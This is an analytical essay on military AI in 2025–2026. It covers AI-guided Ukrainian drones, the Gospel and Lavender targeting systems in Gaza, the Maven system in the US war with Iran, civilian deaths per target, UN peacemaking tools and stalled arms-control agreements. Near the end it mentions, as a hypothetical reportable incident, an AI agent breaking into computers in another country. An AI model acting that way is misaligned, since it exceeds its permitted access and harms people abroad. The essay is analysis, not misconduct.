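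Armies wanted AI guidance mainly because of jamming. A pilot flies a small drone by watching video from its camera, and the enemy drowns out the radio signal with noise, often in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the signal. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small image-recognition program on the drone follows it from frame to frame, steering to keep it in the centre of the picture until the drone hits. The distance at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Terminal guidance of this kind is AI assistance because a person chooses the vehicle, but a drone that can track a marked truck needs only a further software change to pick one itself.

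CSIS's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs almost seven drones per hit on average at a 15% success rate, and 1.3 at 75%. This fits the interviewees' statement that one or two drones now often do the work of eight or nine.

Breaking Defense (2025) relays an estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If it met that goal, and guided drones were three to four times as likely to hit as unguided ones, the same number of drones would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI targeting spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026.

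AI's contribution may be smaller than this, for two reasons. First, many of the people interviewed make or use the drones, and nobody seems to have published hit rates from a controlled comparison. Second, armies can also beat jamming without AI, by using drones that unroll a thin glass fibre behind them and receive the pilot's commands through it. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army with 38 interviews, reports that these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and have since flown 40 to 50. The fibre is heavy and catches on trees, but without AI guidance both armies would presumably have used more of it, so AI's effect is the difference between AI-guided drones and fibre-controlled ones.

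### Attack and defence in Ukraine

Drones have made movement near the front very dangerous, which mostly helps the defender. Latvian intelligence thinks they reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough, and the Kyiv Independent describes Russian advances as largely stalled in 2026. But drones also help attackers who can strike behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, assessed that Russia's months-long drone and glide-bomb campaign against Ukrainian supply routes likely enabled advances near Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole (ISW).

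A stalemate doesn't necessarily make a war less severe. Britain counted over 35,000 Russian casualties in March 2026, the most in any month of the war, although Russia was gaining little ground. Defences that prevent a breakthrough save people an advancing army would have killed, but they can also keep a war going for years.

In the air war over Ukraine's cities, Russia sends waves of Shahed drones, which cost about $35,000 each, against power stations. Ukraine can't afford to stop them all with missiles that can cost millions of dollars each, so it now also uses interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $5,000. Even at $5,000 each, it could lose six interceptors for every Shahed and still spend less than Russia. Molloy reports that Ukraine stopped 92% of the Shahed-type drones in May 2026. One of her interviewees, who works with interceptors, said that manufacturers wanted to make them fully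 autonomous but had not managed it yet, so human pilots deserve much of the credit.

Even if Ukraine stops 92% of drones, 80 get through when Russia launches 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about missile defence applies here, since a defence that stops a fixed share of attacks gets no safer as both sides grow. The same applies to Ukraine's strikes on Russia. Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to research from the British institute RUSI reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, but Ukrainian officials and analysts estimate that such strikes have put about a third of Russia's oil-refining capacity out of action.

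Drones also killed at least 1,376 civilians and wounded at least 10,089 in 2025, more than all other weapons combined and almost three times the toll of 2024. These figures come from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which quotes analysts citing the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of investigators. UNN also reports that Russian forces in the Kherson region hunt civilians with small drones, a practice called "human safari". A pilot with a live camera can usually see whom he is attacking, so accuracy protects civilians only if he wants to spare them. Again, the count includes every kind of drone and doesn't separate out those with AI.

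### Target selection in Gaza

In Gaza, the controversy is about software that helps choose targets for human crews to bomb. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper about military uses of the term, distinguishes these systems from ones that only process intelligence. It argues that target recommendations let people hand over the moral and legal work of deciding who might die. Even if a person makes the final decision, the way the software presents a recommendation can make them more likely to accept it.

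The best-known account comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officials. According to the text of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, a system called the Gospel marks buildings that militants supposedly use, and another called Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The officials said that people barely checked Lavender's suggestions and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, John reports for CNN.

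The Israeli military disputes this. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports both accounts. According to Washington Post reporting in the NZ Herald, the military also requires an officer to sign off on every recommendation and says its tools have "minimised collateral damage".

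The two accounts conflict less than they seem. A database that cross-references phone records and membership lists can work as a target list if officers approve its entries quickly. The accounts differ mainly on how carefully officers checked the entries, which the military's logs could settle. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can verify the claims without full access to the systems.

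The error rate is also hard to interpret. The investigation reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean up to 3,700 mistakes, though the air force did not necessarily bomb everyone marked. The officials gave no comparable error rate for human analysts. The software made identifications more accurate if analysts working alone would have been wrong 20% of the time, but much less accurate if they would have been wrong 2% of the time. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a paper strongly critical of Israel, cites findings that four of the military's digital tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". Those findings also lack a human baseline.

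Much of the harm came from human decisions. According to the investigation, commanders preferred to use unguided bombs against suspected junior militants, often in their homes, and for some weeks accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspect. With stricter limits, use of the same software would have led to far fewer deaths.

But the software probably made those decisions matter more. +972 also reported that in earlier campaigns, the Israeli air force ran out of military targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. If so, a shortage of targets used to limit the bombing. The Gospel removed that limit, and a permissive rule then applied to thousands of buildings instead of hundreds.

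### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States used AI more openly against Iran. Michael Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the Maven Smart System worked, drawing mostly on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. A commander could select a target on the screen, and the software would suggest which unit should attack it, with what weapon and from what direction. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Maven had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, and still did for a time after the Pentagon broke with the company.

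US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI cut work that usually takes hours or even days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision (Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

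Critics doubt that people could properly check so many targets. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that approval might become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. The speed alone doesn't prove that the checks were inadequate. If a team of officers spent an hour on each target, 42 teams working around the clock could have reviewed 1,000 in a day, and the US military is large enough to have staffed them. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war. But the Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so outsiders can't rule out that approval was a formality.

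The deadliest known mistake shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is to blame. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly children. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school. Klare writes that AI's role is unclear. He cites a preliminary military assessment that someone had added the site to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. He also cites a New York Times report in which officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Both accounts could be partly right. Software that uses an outdated map will repeat the map's error, and a faster process leaves people less time to catch it.

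### More targets, more deaths

Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, compared the pace of several bombing campaigns using the armed forces' public statements. The last column of the table divides the civilian deaths given in Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by the number of targets. Airwars didn't calculate this ratio.

| Campaign | Declared targets per day | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per 100 targets |
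|---|---|---|---|
| US in Yemen, 2025 (52 days) | 20 | At least 258 | 26 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 (12 days) | 75 | Over 200 | 22 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 (first month) | 478 | Over 6,000 | About 40 |
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 (first days) | About 1,000 | Over 1,100 | 28 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 (first day) | 1,600 | At least 271 | 17 |

Across these campaigns, the number of targets hit per day varied by a factor of 80, while civilian deaths per target varied by a factor of less than 2.5. Daily civilian deaths therefore depended much more on how many targets the armed forces hit than on how many people died at each one. If AI mainly lets air forces hit more targets, this pattern suggests that it makes the early days of a war deadlier, even if each strike kills no more people than before.

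The ratios are rough. Airwars warns against predicting civilian harm from the number of targets, because population density, the type of target and pilots' rules also affect it. The Gaza ratio assumes that the pace of the first 23 days continued for the whole month. The death count for Iran in 2026 comes from HRANA, an Iranian rights group, and roughly 15% of those deaths may have happened at the school in Minab, so one bad entry on a target list can noticeably change the ratio. Most importantly, no row shows a campaign without AI. Israel used The Gospel in Gaza, and the United States had used Maven for strikes in Iraq and Syria by 2024, according to RTÉ.

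A campaign with a higher daily toll could still kill fewer people overall if it ends sooner, and American officers say that speed kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. But the longest campaign in the table had the slowest pace and one of the lowest tolls.

### Why nobody can compare a war with and without AI

Researchers can't rerun the bombing of Gaza with human analysts alone to see how AI affected the number of deaths. Comparing different wars doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because armies change several things at once. Within days of the October 2023 attacks, Israel used more AI, loosened its limits on civilian deaths and fought a larger campaign. Any of these could explain a rise in deaths.

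Comparing strikes within a war would be better. Researchers would need a record of which targets the software suggested, who approved them, what weapon the crew used and who died. They could then compare AI-suggested strikes with others on similar buildings in similar neighbourhoods. Armies keep some of this information but classify it. Even if researchers had it, commanders might have used AI for the easier cases, which would make it look more accurate than it is. A staggered introduction would help. If a shortage of guidance chips meant some Ukrainian brigades got them months before others, for instance, researchers could compare the brigades during the gap.

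The closest published comparisons cover single steps. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that analysts in a US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow. This compares people with software directly, but only on recognising an object in an image, not on deciding whether to bomb it. The software has surely improved since. The success rates that CSIS collected in Ukraine compare drones with and without guidance, but different crews may have flown them in different conditions.

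Early results also go out of date. Data from Ukraine's armed forces show that GMLRS guided rockets, which don't depend on AI, hit their targets nearly 70% of the time in 2022 but often only about 8% in 2025, because Russian defences adapted. AI-guided drones could lose their advantage in the same way if armies learn to fool the drones' cameras.

### AI in peacemaking

The United Nations has used AI to consult large groups of people during peace processes. In June 2020, the UN envoy for Yemen held a two-day online consultation with more than 500 Yemenis. The UN mission in Libya later held several, with up to about 1,000 people each. Participants typed answers to a question in their own dialect and voted on a sample of other people's answers. Software used the votes to estimate what share of all participants, including those who had not seen an answer, would support it. A mediator could learn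 within about an hour which proposals had broad support.

This resembles the first steps of the Habermas Machine, but with people living through a war. Participants need an internet connection and enough safety to speak freely, and the people with guns don't have to accept the result. Libya's rivals signed a ceasefire in October 2020, around the time of the first consultations there, but they had been negotiating it separately. The elections planned for December 2021, which many Libyans wanted, didn't take place. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Peacemaking* (2021) describes the Libyan experience, but Colin Irwin wrote it with colleagues who included UN staff who ran the consultations and a founder of the company that made the software. Nobody seems to have independently tested whether the consultations changed the outcome.

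Sensors can help monitor a ceasefire. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) watched the front line in eastern Ukraine with patrols, cameras, drones, acoustic sensors and satellite images, and recorded hundreds of thousands of violations. People did most of the analysis, but software could do some of it by comparing two images of the same place and flagging anything new that looks like a tank or a crater.

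False alarms are a problem when violations are rare. Suppose a program checks images of 10,000 places a day, of which 10 contain a real violation. If it detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other places, it finds 9 real violations and raises about 100 false alarms. The program is still useful, because an analyst has to check only about 109 images instead of 10,000. But if a monitoring mission published the alarms automatically, more than 90% of its accusations would be false.

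Better detection also doesn't make anyone comply. Soldiers jammed and shot at the OSCE's drones, and Russia invaded despite eight years of daily reports. American technicians monitored two passes in the Sinai desert with much simpler sensors from 1976 to 1980, and Egypt and Israel kept the peace there. Both governments wanted their agreement to last, so each benefited from proof that the other was keeping it.

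Mediators have received less help from AI so far. The UN has used translation and text-sorting software, and *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter, 2022) describes work with a mediation team on notes from the Yemen talks. The researchers' tools sort the notes by topic and estimate how far apart the parties are on each one. Such tools could save a small team weeks of reading, or help a new mediator learn what the parties had already rejected. The researchers assessed the tools with their intended users but did not measure whether they improved the talks.

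The lack of results from peacemaking tools is partly due to slow and unclear feedback. A mediator may wait years to find out whether a peace held, and even then can't tell how much the software contributed. A Ukrainian drone unit learns within minutes whether its software worked, and Molloy describes tactics and equipment changing from week to week. Military AI would therefore probably improve faster than peacemaking tools even if both had the same budget.

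### What the agreements require

International humanitarian law already covers military AI. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. Governments have used three forums to discuss adding rules specifically for AI, but none has yet produced a binding limit.

| Agreement | Who agreed | What it requires |
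|---|---|---|
| "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | 45 states, without the US, China or Russia | Nothing legally |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The parties to a weapons convention with 128 members | Two more years of work on possible rules |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

Delegates from 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 for a summit on responsible military AI. The summit's declaration supports human responsibility for military AI, careful testing and respect for international law. It isn't legally binding, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, treats endorsements as a measure of political support. By that measure, support has fallen. More than 60 states endorsed the document from the 2024 summit, while 40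 had endorsed the new one by late February 2026. Spain's foreign ministry later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits and China the first, but both countries declined this time. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitate.

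The summit's own expert commission recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the declaration leaves this out. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state had either voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear forces or abstained. Most of these governments have said in some form that humans will stay in control, so they seem to object more to a binding commitment than to the principle.

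After more than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, supporters of a treaty hoped that a review conference in November 2026 would start negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

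Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Until then, no state has to give up or change any weapon. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

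Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, more than enough to start. Governments wrote their own treaties this way for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and many countries then destroyed their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A ban without them would do little about the rivalries most likely to produce a large war, although it might make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to buy elsewhere. Compliance would also be hard to verify.

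After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Both governments commit to "exchange views" and set up the channel, but the statements set no limits on what AI either country may build or use.

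In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on. His main example was an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Other experts mentioned an accidental cyberattack on a hospital, or an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The September statements don't define an incident, so it is unclear whether a clash between two military drones would count.
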